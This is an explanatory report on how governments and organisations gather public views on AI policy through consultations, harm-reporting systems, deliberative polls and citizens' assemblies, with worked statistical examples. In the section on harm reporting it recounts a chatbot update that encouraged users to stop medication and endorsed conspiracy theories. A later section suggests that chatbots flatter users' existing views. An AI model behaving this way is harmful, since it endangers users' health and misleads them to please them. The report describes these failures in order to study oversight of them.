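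The summary also rarely gives the number of people who held a view, using phrases such as "many" and "general consensus" instead. Geist (2026) criticised the result in *An Illusion of Consensus*. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* describes a count of keywords in the submissions, which the site took as evidence of a divided public. Keywords are a crude measure, since people who mention regulation may want more of it or less. Still, outsiders could attempt a count because ISED had published the data.

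ISED's full summary mentions the division, describing deep scepticism and warnings of an AI bubble. The short version on the department's website, *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, leaves these out and lists recommendations, so someone who read only that version would see far more agreement.

The government launched its strategy in June 2026. *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that it included AI training for all Canadians and a public supercomputer, both of which fit respondents' requests. It also aimed to raise AI adoption from about 12% to 60% by 2034, although respondents had urged caution. Respondents had also called for independent audits and strict liability laws, but *PM Carney government's AI strategy pledges thousands of jobs, lacks safety details* (Ha, 2026) found that the strategy lacked detail on safety. *5 things you need to know about Canada's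 new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) described it as short on detail overall. A government task force had also recommended AI education and more computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the public's replies contributed.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 11,520 | 10,068 | More than 11,300 |
| Who replied | Mostly creators and rights holders | More than 9,000 individuals, 755 organisations | 83% individuals, 17% on behalf of organisations |
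| Analysis | About 80 officials, without AI | Official method unclear; IAPP compared organisations' replies with the plan | Four language models, with human checks |
| Outcome | Government dropped its preferred option and postponed reform | Plan matched some common requests but omitted copyright, privacy law and safeguards | Strategy included training and computing power, with few safety details |

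### Collecting reports of harm after release

A consultation closes on a fixed date, often before anyone has experienced the effects of a new policy or product. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a permanent way for people to report problems with AI systems already in use.

Their motivating example is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. Users posted examples of the model encouraging people to stop taking medication and endorsing conspiracy theories, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. The complaints worked partly because the fault affected many people and was entertaining to post about. A fault that harmed only a small group might never have attracted enough attention.

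Under the proposal, people would report specific experiences with a particular system. An administrator would combine the reports over time and look for patterns. Certain patterns would trigger action, such as an investigation or a return to an earlier version. The administrator could be the company that made the system, an organisation that uses it (such as a hospital), or an outside body.

The United States already collects reports about vaccines this way. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of the reports helped show that the risk was higher in younger men. By contrast, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards complaints to banks, which must respond to each one. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in those complaints. They conclude that collecting reports isn't enough unless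 someone is responsible for analysing them together.

A system for reporting problems could reveal harms that nobody had thought to ask about, and could collect reports from people who would never answer a government consultation. But people who report problems also select themselves, so the number of reports doesn't show how common a problem is. Comparing groups requires an assumption about how readily each group reports problems.

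Suppose one group makes up 20% of a bank's loan applicants but files 40% of the reports of unfair treatment by the bank's algorithm. Its members file about 2.7 times as many reports per applicant as everyone else. If the reports are genuine and the group's members are at most twice as likely to report a given problem, they must experience problems at least 1.3 times as often. If they might be three times as likely to report one, the figures no longer show any difference in treatment.

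A company that runs its own consultation can correct its system quickly, but it can also keep the findings to itself. An outside body can publish the findings and put pressure on the company, but it can't change the system and may struggle to find long-term funding.

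## Deliberative polls: asking people before and after they discuss

People who respond to a consultation already care enough to write in, while most people who answer an ordinary poll haven't thought much about the question. James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to address both problems. The organiser chooses whom to invite, then gives them time and information.

### How the method works

In September 2019, 523 Americans travelled to Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They received balanced briefing materials that experts from both parties had vetted, according to *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026). They discussed immigration, health care and three other divisive subjects in moderated small groups, questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other, and completed surveys before and after.

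Meta's forum on how AI chatbots should behave took the same steps online, over a weekend in October 2023. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) give the number of people at each step in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. YouGov first surveyed about 16,300 members of its opt-in panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A third of them, 5,476 people, said they were interested in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and assigned the other 1,502 to a control group, which would answer the questionnaire twice without a briefing or discussion. In the end, 1,545 people took part and 1,108 members of the control group completed the second survey.

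The participants received background on 38 policy proposals, with arguments for and against, which an advisory committee had vetted. They then met by video in small groups, each made up of people from one country. Software moderated the discussions by running the queue of speakers, prompting people who hadn't spoken, intervening when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda. Towards the end of each discussion, it helped the group agree on questions for a panel of competing experts. Afterwards the participants answered the questionnaire again, rating most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

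A deliberative poll estimates what a country's people would think if they all spent a similar weekend on the subject, not what they will think next year. Opinions that don't change are also results, as Chang and colleagues point out, because participants kept them after hearing the case against them. Fishkin himself is sometimes less careful to say that the result is hypothetical. In Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, an announcement from the university centre that houses his lab, he said the Meta forum had revealed "the public's considered judgments."

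The quality of the estimate depends partly on who takes part. Chang and colleagues call the participants highly representative, and the weighted sample matched each population on age, gender and education. They also checked that participants and controls had similar opinions at the start. But both groups included only people who had said yes to the idea of a discussion, so that check can't show whether the two-thirds who didn't say yes think differently. Only 39% of the people then invited attended the weekend discussion.

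It also depends on how much participants learned. The briefing materials answered all five factual questions on the questionnaire. The share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to "hallucinate" (roughly, to make things up) rose from 34% to 50%. In Germany it rose from 40% to 60%, but in Brazil only from 25% to 33%. Fewer than a quarter of American participants could say afterwards what kind of data language models learn from. Participants were better informed than respondents to an ordinary poll, but many still didn't know basic facts about chatbots.

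### What changed in Meta's forum on chatbots

Meta asked what principles should guide the way AI chatbots deal with users. The clearest movement was on personal data.

| Share in favour, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations even if the user isn't informed | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
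| Make chatbots as humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 53% → 63% | 53% → 58% | 46% → 62% | 47% → 52% |
| Limit chatbots to friendly companionship, not romance | 73% → 78% | 78% → 78% | 70% → 77% | 68% → 73% |

The control group shows how much of this to credit to the discussions. American participants' average rating for using past conversations without informing the user fell by 0.97 points on the ten-point scale. That was about 0.6 more than the controls' rating fell, so the controls' rating must have fallen by nearly 0.4, even though they had no briefing and heard no experts. Perhaps the first questionnaire had got them thinking. In Germany the participants' rating fell by 0.91, but the controls' fell by about half as much, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

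Support among Americans for stopping an entertainment chatbot from answering questions outside its role rose by nearly 16 points after discussion, to 58%. But the share answering "don't know" fell by almost 11 points, so much of the new support probably came from people forming a view for the first time. The control group also became more favourable, and the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant.

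Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 proposals in each of the four countries, for a total of 144 comparisons. Thirty were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about seven, so discussion did change some opinions. The effect was uneven, with eleven significant differences in Spain and only four in the United States, when chance would produce about two per country. The finding on data is the best supported, because participants in Brazil, Spain and the United States all turned against the undisclosed use of past conversations significantly more than the controls did.

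Chang and colleagues hope the results will help makers of AI platforms reduce risks, but they don't report any change Meta made to its chatbots in response.

### The companies' forum on AI agents

In November 2025, 503 people in India and the United States deliberated on AI agents in the forum that Meta ran with five other companies. Besides the caution about medical and financial tasks, participants in both countries wanted agents that adapt to a user's culture. According to Meta, they preferred that agents ask users about their culture rather than guess it from their location or language.

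That is a usable instruction for a product designer, since guessing is easier to build and less bother for the user. But neither Meta's summary nor the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement gives percentages for these findings, so readers can't tell a narrow majority from a near-consensus, or whether anybody changed their mind. Neither document names a product that a company changed. In the Stanford announcement, Cohere's chief AI officer said the results underscored the importance of the company's existing "key focus areas," which may well be true but doesn't commit Cohere to anything new. The lab planned another forum for 2026, with more companies.

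### Colorado's AI law, and how big a difference has to be

Stanford's October 2025 deliberation dealt with Colorado's 2024 AI act, which legislators were struggling to revise. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) notes that the act was the country's first comprehensive law of its kind. The magazine Governing reported that an attempt to revise it collapsed in August 2025, and that a major sticking point was how much liability AI developers and the companies that deploy their systems should bear for discriminatory decisions. The agenda for Stanford's participants two months later included the legal responsibilities of developers and deployers, consumer rights, and the use of AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing.

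The national part had 202 participants and 273 controls. Suppose that after the discussions 60% of participants supported some provision, compared with 53% of controls. Both groups are samples, so both figures carry error, and the margin for the difference between them combines the two:

**margin for a difference = 1.96 × √(p(1−p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))**

With *p* at 0.5, *n₁* at 202 and *n₂* at 273, the margin is 9.1 percentage points, so the 7-point gap in this example could be due to chance. For the 52 participants and 67 controls from Colorado, whom the law would bind, the margin is 18.1 points, and only a very large difference could be distinguished from chance.

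Measuring change in the same people is more precise. Most people give the same answer twice, and someone who doesn't move adds no noise to the measurement of movement, whatever their opinion is. Imagine that 15% of the 202 national participants switched to supporting a provision and 5% switched away from it, a net gain of 10 points. The margin of error for that gain depends on how many people switched:

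**margin for a change = 1.96 × √((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)**

Here *a* is the share who switched towards the provision and *b* is the share who switched away. With *a* = 0.15 and *b* = 0.05, the margin of error is 6.0 points. It would have been 9.8 points if the organiser had polled 202 people before the discussion and a different 202 afterwards.

But the 10-point gain alone doesn't show that the discussions caused it, because controls change their answers too. If 8% of the controls switched towards the provision and 6% switched away, their net gain was 2 points, and the estimated effect of the discussions is the other 8. The margin of error for that estimate combines the errors in both groups' changes.

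| Margin of error, in percentage points | National (202 and 273) | Colorado (52 and 67) |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers, participants against controls | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| Change among participants | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Participants' change minus controls' change | 7.5 | 14.8 |

In this example, an 8-point effect barely exceeds the margin nationally and is far below it in Colorado. These margins are best cases, because weighting widens them. With dozens of questions, a few differences will also exceed the margin by chance. Ratings from 0 to 10 help somewhat, because they capture people who changed their views without switching sides.

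Comparing changes also accounts for differences between the groups before discussion, as the German part of Meta's forum shows. One proposal was that informed users should be able to use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships. Participants became more permissive, with their rating rising from 3.77 before the discussions to 4.31 afterward, while the controls' rating hardly moved, from 4.83 to 4.76. Looking only at the final ratings would wrongly suggest that discussion had made people stricter, because the participants still ended below the controls.

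The German groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 proposals before the discussions, far more than in the other countries. Five of Germany's eight significant effects were on those 13 proposals, and in all five the gap between the groups had shrunk or reversed by the second survey. Discussion may have caused this, but if the first survey exaggerated those gaps by chance, the second would probably have shown smaller ones anyway. The German effects therefore deserve less confidence than the Spanish ones.

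According to Government Technology, a Colorado state working group launched in October 2025, the month of the deliberation, and later unanimously supported a framework that would require companies to tell people in advance when AI plays a part in consequential decisions about them. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that in May 2026, weeks before the original act would have taken effect, the state replaced it with a lighter law centred on disclosure. The working group is the obvious source of that law, and any influence of Stanford's participants would be hard to separate from the group's.

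The rewrite also made part of the exercise outdated within seven months. Colorado has repealed the act whose provisions participants discussed, though their views on who should be liable for a discriminatory algorithm are still relevant to the next dispute. The narrower replacement may not last either. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may preempt even that version.

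### Can a hypothetical public speak for the real one?

Revel and Pénigaud objected that a deliberative poll represents a public that doesn't exist. The objection is strongest where discussion reverses a majority, which happened on some questions in Meta's forum but not others. About two-thirds of Americans already favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users were informed and could delete them, and discussion enlarged that majority. On that proposal, a company could follow the opinion people reached after discussion without going against the public's existing view.

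Before the discussions, Americans favoured letting AI use past conversations without informing the user by 44% to 36%. Afterwards they opposed it by 52% to 34%. A company can't follow both results. If it follows the second, it protects its users from something that more of them would have accepted than rejected when first asked. That seems easy to defend, since the company knows far more than its users do about what it might do with the data, and the users lose little. A legislature would find it harder to justify placing burdens on everybody for the sake of an opinion most voters don't hold.

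Fishkin's defenders can reply that the estimate was always conditional on people discussing the issue first. An official who wants to know whether a policy would survive a serious public debate learns more from people who have debated it than from people who haven't. This is a good reason to treat the result as advice, but the result is less useful as a prediction, because real campaigns don't supply balanced briefings or make opponents sit in the same small group.

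A more ambitious reply is to have far more of the public deliberate. In 2004 Fishkin and the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a "Deliberation Day," on which the whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before a national election. Finding human moderators for so many groups would be a serious obstacle, so *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether an automated moderator can produce some of the effects researchers have found in face-to-face groups. If it can, many more people could take part. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

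Some evidence suggests that a weekend of discussion can have lasting effects on those who take part, though it doesn't change the views of the rest of the electorate. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed the participants in America in One Room and their control group again about a year later, and found significant differences in voting intentions, which they reported in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*

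### Fixed options, briefings and sponsors

Participants in a deliberative poll can question experts, but they can't rewrite the proposals. If a small group in Meta's forum had thought of a better rule for chatbots than any of the 38 proposals, the final questionnaire would have had no place for it. Members of citizens' assemblies, by contrast, write their own recommendations.

Organisers also need the fixed questionnaire to compare answers before and after discussion, and against a control group. A careful organiser can include likely compromises in the questions. Stanford, for example, asked about past conversations with no safeguards, with notice, and with notice plus a way to delete them. After discussion, Americans' answers to the first and third versions differed by 44 points, more than any change the discussions caused.

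Detailed options can also expose disagreement that a summary would hide. Participants in both Meta-sponsored forums wanted chatbots or agents to disclose that they are AI. But when participants in the chatbot forum considered how often, no option won a majority in any country. After discussion, 39% of American participants chose the first time a user registers, 37% chose periodic reminders and 19% chose every response. "People want transparency" would be a fair summary of that result, but it would let a company choose whichever of the three options suited it best.

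The briefing materials are harder to defend with numbers, because even accurate, vetted materials can steer people by what they leave out. After Meta's forum, the share of participants who said AI has a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points in all four countries. A sceptic might distrust this result because an AI company paid for the forum.

Participants took in criticism along with praise, which doesn't fit a simple sales pitch. The share of Americans who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by nearly 12 points, and the share who called chatbots helpful against loneliness rose by about 6. Trying the product could also explain the warmer view, since the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71% between the two surveys. A stronger test of the briefings would give random halves of the participants different materials, written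 by different teams that each aimed for balance, and check whether the two halves reached similar opinions.

Vetting can't help with questions that never reach the agenda. Meta chose the four countries for its chatbot forum, and all four have large numbers of Meta users. The forum on agents asked how people should use agents and where users see the most value in them, which assumes that companies will release them. Stanford CDDRL's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* describes its subject as questions that the AI industry is already considering. A sponsor has a decent reason to ask about choices it faces, since it can act on the answers. But participants who thought companies should wait a few years to release agents had no proposal to vote for, so their considered judgment on that point went unrecorded. The same limit could affect other deliberative projects. Malkin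 and Alnemr's *Big Tech-Driven Deliberative Projects* lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic alongside Meta as sponsors, which raises the question of how independent such projects can be.

### Deliberation as a standard for AI's influence

Chatbots also change people's political opinions, and it is hard to say when that is acceptable. A user may change their mind because they learned how a tax credit works, which benefits them, or because the chatbot manipulated them. We can't judge the influence by the direction of the change, because people disagree about which direction is right. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose comparing these changes with those in deliberative polls. If conversations with a chatbot move people's opinions roughly the way balanced briefings and discussion do, that is some reason to think the influence is benign.

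They took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, including the first America in One Room and the US part of Meta's chatbot forum. They then recruited 4,088 Americans online to talk with one of six language models from 2025, among them GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed a group of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Everyone rated the proposals before and after the conversation.

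The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said afterwards that their views had changed. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it after the chatbot conversations. An association that strong would arise by chance about 2% of the time for the political questions and 1% for those about chatbots. It didn't appear among the people who talked about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The six models hardly differed in their effects.

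However, the chatbot conversations left the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican practically unchanged, while the original deliberative polls narrowed it by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear, but they didn't test this. It may also matter that someone talking with a chatbot never has to face a person from the other party.

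The benchmark depends on the quality of its polls. More than half of its proposals, 34 of the 65, come from the American part of Meta's forum, where only four shifts differed significantly from those in the control group. Random error in the polls would tend to hide a real association, so this problem doesn't undermine the overall finding. But a mismatch on any one proposal is very weak evidence about a model. The polls will also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues had already left out immigration because too much had changed since participants discussed it in 2019.

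Hewitt and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the benchmark. A chatbot might have a good reason for moving someone the opposite way, such as a relevant fact that the briefing materials lacked. They recommend investigating large mismatches one at a time, and they are especially concerned about those that would benefit the company that made the model.

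## Citizens' assemblies: recommendations from people chosen by lottery

Members of a citizens' assembly start from a question and write and vote on their own recommendations, whereas participants in a deliberative poll start from a list of proposals. Organisers also call these groups citizens' juries, civic assemblies or panels, depending on their size and the country. The *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a nonprofit that promotes the method, cites an OECD count of 733 minipublics between 1986 and October 2023.

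The organiser usually begins by inviting thousands of randomly chosen people, most of whom ignore the invitation. The organiser then holds a second lottery among those who accept, weighted so that those selected resemble the population in age, sex, education and where they live. Members hear from experts, draft recommendations with the help of facilitators, and vote. A recommendation passes only if it wins at least the share of the vote that the organiser set in advance, such as 80%. Finally, the authority that asked for advice responds to the recommendations, which has been the weakest step in the assemblies on AI so far.

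### How the two lotteries work

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, held an assembly for French-speaking Switzerland with researchers from the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the selection in unusual detail. Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Each recipient got a letter with a short questionnaire that asked about AI and whether they would come to a four-day assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and free to attend.

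The organisers then drew 40 members from the 177 volunteers. The more under-represented a volunteer's group was, the higher their chance of selection. When someone dropped out, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

People who volunteer for four days of discussion aren't typical, and the centre measured some of the differences.

| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
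|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| On the political right (8–10 on a 0–10 scale) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Living in Vaud, EPFL's home canton | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The second lottery more than reversed the tilt towards educated people and partly corrected the other two. But the group is so small that 8.1% of it is three people. The survey respondents are also an imperfect benchmark, because only about a tenth of the people who got the letter replied. The centre suspects that some of the others felt they didn't know enough about AI.

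### What balancing can't correct

The second lottery corrects only for traits the organiser chooses to balance. For an assembly on AI, the most important trait may be what people already think of AI.

Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people, half of whom are worried about AI. Worried people are keener to take part, so 4% of them accept, compared with 2% of the others. This gives the organiser 200 worried volunteers and 100 unworried ones. A random draw of 40 volunteers would include about 27 worried people, rather than the 20 that would match the people invited.

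Balancing by sex would hardly help, even if women were much more worried than men. Suppose 60% of the 5,000 women invited are worried, and 40% of the 5,000 men.

| | Worried | Not worried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who volunteer | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Men who volunteer | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Assembly of 20 women and 20 men | About 26 | About 14 | 66% |

The assembly has the right number of women, but two-thirds of its members are worried, since worried people of both sexes were twice as likely as others to volunteer. Balancing by age would not fix this, for the same reason.

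An organiser could instead ask people about AI in the invitation and balance the assembly on their answers. In this example, giving unworried volunteers twice the chance of selection would restore the even split. The Swiss organisers could have tried this, since their questionnaire asked how people felt about AI, but they balanced on general political views. To do it properly, they would also have needed a good poll of how worried the whole population was.

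The bias could favour either side, or both. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, 29 residents took part in a civic assembly on AI in May and June 2026. According to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), many arrived with strong views. Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school, came because she was "very against AI." Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, hoped to help the county use it more efficiently. People who don't much care about AI are the most likely to be missing from such a group, and they may be a large part of the public.

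### Estimates, reasons and proposals

Even a perfect lottery would leave a large sampling error. A poll of 40 people has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If 24 members of a 40-person assembly (60%) voted for a proposal, the share of the population that would do so after the same discussions could be from about 45% to 75%.

Organisers answer that assemblies exist to produce reasons and proposals, and that anyone who wants an estimate should run a poll. This is a good answer, because a proposal can be worth adopting whoever thought of it, and one member with a relevant experience is enough for the group to hear about it. If 10% of the population has had a particular experience with AI, a random group of 40 has a 98.5% chance of including at least one such person (1 − 0.9⁴⁰). For an experience shared by 5% of people, the chance is 87%. So 40 people are far too few to measure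 opinion but enough to bring in most common experiences, although an experience shared by only 2% of people would be missing almost half the time.

The Swiss exercise used a survey to measure opinion and an assembly to develop proposals. In the survey, 59% of respondents were very worried about job losses. The assembly proposed taxing AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and changing unemployment insurance to help people move into new work. Of the survey's respondents, 90% thought AI systems should always tell users that they are dealing with a machine. The assembly came up with a label to prove that a human had made something. A pollster would probably not have thought of this idea, but could now ask the whole country about it.

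But organisers and politicians don't always keep to the modest claim. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, the nonprofit that ran the Snohomish assembly, considered its recommendations a good representative look at how people feel about AI, according to *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026). Nate Nehring, a county council member who supported the assembly, told KNKX that it would help him "to know where the public is at." Both were treating the votes of 29 people as a poll, and a poll of that size has a margin of error of 18 points.

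The distinction would matter even more if an assembly made decisions for other people. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies," which would decide on the public's behalf whether companies may use people's data, for example to train AI models. If the people who volunteered were unusually relaxed about privacy, everyone else would have to live with their decision, whereas they could reject an idea they disagreed with.

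### Who teaches the members, and who limits the topic

In Switzerland, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the introductory lecture on AI and spoke again the next day. Members also heard from two national parliamentarians and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++. They identified eight groups of issues, cut them to five, and edited their final proposals together. The proposals included a federal AI office, an independent audit body, and lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL named as an example of a recipient.

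A proposal to fund the organiser deserves some suspicion, especially when the organiser also provided the main expert. But members may have favoured universities anyway. In the earlier survey, 57% of respondents had high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10% for technology companies. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. That rating is more reassuring about how the staff behaved than about the content, because people new to a subject can't easily tell what a lecture has left out.

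Snohomish had a wider range of speakers, including law and technology professors, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway. One was Al Hleileh, whose company, Civic Marketplace, supported and helped write Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article praising the assembly. In it, Hleileh says that residents could see AI was capable of improving public services, and that their real question was whom it would serve. KNKX, whose reporter had also spoken to the group, reported more division. When members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, one asked why they were there at all.

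No county employees spoke, although members were writing rules for them. The county executive's office kept its staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected, and Nehring had recommended sending people from the IT department. Staff could have answered factual questions in public and then left before the drafting began. Keeping them out entirely made it harder for members to learn how the tools worked in practice and which rules would be difficult to follow.

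The organiser also limits the topic by setting the assembly's question, or remit. In Snohomish, the question was how the county government should use AI. Rhodes complained that facilitators were "very dismissive" when members raised the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controlled. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and after some argument the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. But most people won't do unpaid extra work to get a subject into the report.

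A broad remit can make recommendations harder to carry out. The Swiss members could discuss almost anything related to AI, and their proposals included more money for sports clubs, scouts and theatre, so that people would keep meeting in person. That may be a sensible response to the spread of chatbots, but no single official could carry out the whole list. The Snohomish assembly had a narrower remit, and its recommendations were ones that a single county council could turn into rules.

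### What a vote threshold lets through

Each recommendation in Snohomish needed 80% support in an anonymous vote, and 35 of more than 50 reached it. A high threshold gives some protection against a biased pool. In the invented assembly with 27 worried members out of 40, a proposal would need 32 votes, so the worried members couldn't pass anything without persuading at least five others. They would still have more influence over what got drafted.

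The disadvantage of a high threshold is that it removes the questions people disagree on, which may be the ones officials most need help with. The Snohomish members argued at length about whether AI should replace county workers. A recommendation to use AI as a tool for employees, not to replace "an entire department or position class," got 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, one short of the 24 required. With a group this small, a different draw of residents could easily have passed it.

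The only recommendation with unanimous support was that the county should use AI only when it is the best solution to a problem, a principle few people would oppose. But more than 95% also supported more concrete proposals to tell residents immediately when they are dealing with an AI system and to have an employee check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident.

The organisers softened the effect of the threshold by also publishing the recommendations that got between 50% and 80% of the vote, under the heading "broad support." This gives the council more recommendations to consider, but a member could also find support in the report for either side of the argument about jobs. Anyone quoting a recommendation should therefore give its share of the vote.

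An Irish jury on AI in healthcare used the same threshold in 2024 but counted votes differently. Jurors could choose "love it," "like it," "live with it," "lament it" or "loathe it," and a recommendation passed if 80% chose one of the first three. Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens’ Jury on AI in Healthcare*, reports that 25 recommendations passed. The scale is a sensible way to find out what a group can accept, but a recommendation could in principle pass without any juror liking it, so it would be wrong to say that 80% of the jury wanted each one.

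### Gaps in recruitment

Snohomish recruited much as the Swiss did. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says that Civic Genius, which is part of the League, mailed letters to 15,000 random addresses and then used software to draw a representative group of 40. The addresses came from voter files and tax records, which miss some people, so the organisers also delivered about 250 letters by hand to social service organisations and care providers. They offered childcare and paid members $500 for about 40 hours. That is roughly $12.50 an hour, below Washington state's minimum wage, but it covers some of the costs that keep people away.

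Only 32 of the 40 came on the first day, and 29 stayed to the end and voted. This explains why accounts of the assembly differ, since New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes 40 residents deliberating. The software had balanced the original 40, but more than a quarter of them were missing from the vote, which added another round of self-selection.

The Irish jury had only one lottery. IPPOSI, which brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, organised the jury and put out an open call instead of sending random invitations. Any adult living in the country could apply, according to RTÉ, the Irish public broadcaster. More than 500 people expressed interest and 371 completed a detailed application. An independent process then drew 24 of them to match the census on gender, age, location, ethnicity and education.

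An open call attracts people who follow health news or belong to a patient group. A random letter at least reaches people who would never have looked for an assembly. This reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it, since only about one in 40 people who got the Swiss letter volunteered. The Irish organisers, however, had no list of invited people to compare with their applicants, so they couldn't measure the bias as the Swiss did.

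Not every "assembly" is chosen by lottery. In spring 2026 the University of Edinburgh held a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI with 99 people. The university's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes them by sector, as coming from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public. People chosen for their positions can give expert advice, and some will have to carry out whatever the government decides, but they aren't a representative sample of the population. The stakeholder assembly itself recommended that the UK government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with members chosen by lottery.

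### What officials did with the recommendations

The Snohomish council passed a resolution supporting the assembly in 2025 and promised to receive its recommendations formally. Assembly members were due to present them on 8 July 2026. A few days later, Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, reported that the council had recognized the assembly's work, which did not commit it to adopting any of the recommendations. Jared Mead, another council member who supported the project, told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything. He expected the proposals to be "churned and amended," but said he would be disappointed if the council just filed them away. Announcing a discussion with Mead and Nehring that November, New America noted that the assembly had approved 35 recommendations but mentioned no county policy based on them.

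Youngblood had called the recommendations easy to implement because they didn't require anything like a new department. Telling residents when they are talking to AI would be easy, but it would be harder to set up the proposed human oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, which would need members, money and some authority over the departments it checked. The board is probably the best test of how seriously the council takes the assembly.

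Readers can compare the Irish jury's requests with what the government did more than a year later. The jury wanted a national strategy on AI in healthcare by 2026. It also wanted a statutory regulator that could license AI use and impose penalties and, as The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* reports, a separate commissioner for public complaints. In February 2025 the jurors sent an open letter to two ministers asking them to engage with the proposals.

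The government launched a national strategy, AI for Care, on 11 March 2026. eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report* says the strategy is grounded in the jury's recommendations. But the launch announcement, Government of Ireland's *Minister for Health publishes Ireland’s first national AI for Care Strategy*, doesn't mention the jury. It mentions patients and other stakeholders in general, and describes the strategy as fulfilling a commitment in the government's own programme. The health minister's written answer to a parliamentary question a week later, in Dáil Éireann's *Parliamentary Debates* (2026), doesn't mention the jury either.

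The jury may still have had some influence. Richard Greene, the health service's chief clinical information officer, sat on the jury's oversight panel and later helped to present the strategy. Both the jury and the minister insisted that AI should support health workers, not replace them, though a health minister would probably have said this anyway. There is less sign that the jury's more demanding proposals succeeded. The announcement relies on EU law and guidance from an existing health authority, and includes neither a new regulator nor a commissioner.

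In early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government convened 60 people chosen by lottery to discuss AI over three weekends. The panel could advise European leaders on what to do next, but it came too late to affect the main terms of the EU's AI Act, which negotiators had agreed on in December 2023.

No government body commissioned the Swiss assembly. EPFL's AI centre and a private foundation paid for it, and the centre describes the proposals as a "working basis" for further discussion. The centre could promise to publicise them, but it couldn't commit the federal government to responding. An independent sponsor can raise questions that the government would prefer to avoid, but the government can then ignore the recommendations more easily.

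### How France filtered its climate convention

France's citizens' assembly on climate is the best-known example of what happens to an assembly's recommendations. In October 2019, 150 people chosen by lottery began working out how the country could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations. The assembly gave him 149 proposals in June 2020.

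Within days, Macron rejected three of the convention's 149 recommendations: a 4% tax on dividends, a motorway speed limit of 110 km/h and a change to the preamble of the constitution. He accepted the other 146, but many changed on the way into law. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours. The government's law reduced that to two and a half hours, and the ban covered only three routes. The convention also wanted a tax on new cars weighing more than 1,400 kg, but the government set the threshold at 1,800 kg.

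Another proposal was to add environmental protection to the first article of the constitution. Macron agreed to hold a referendum on it, but both chambers of parliament first had to approve the same text. In 2021 they couldn't agree on how strongly to word the state's duty, so the referendum never took place.

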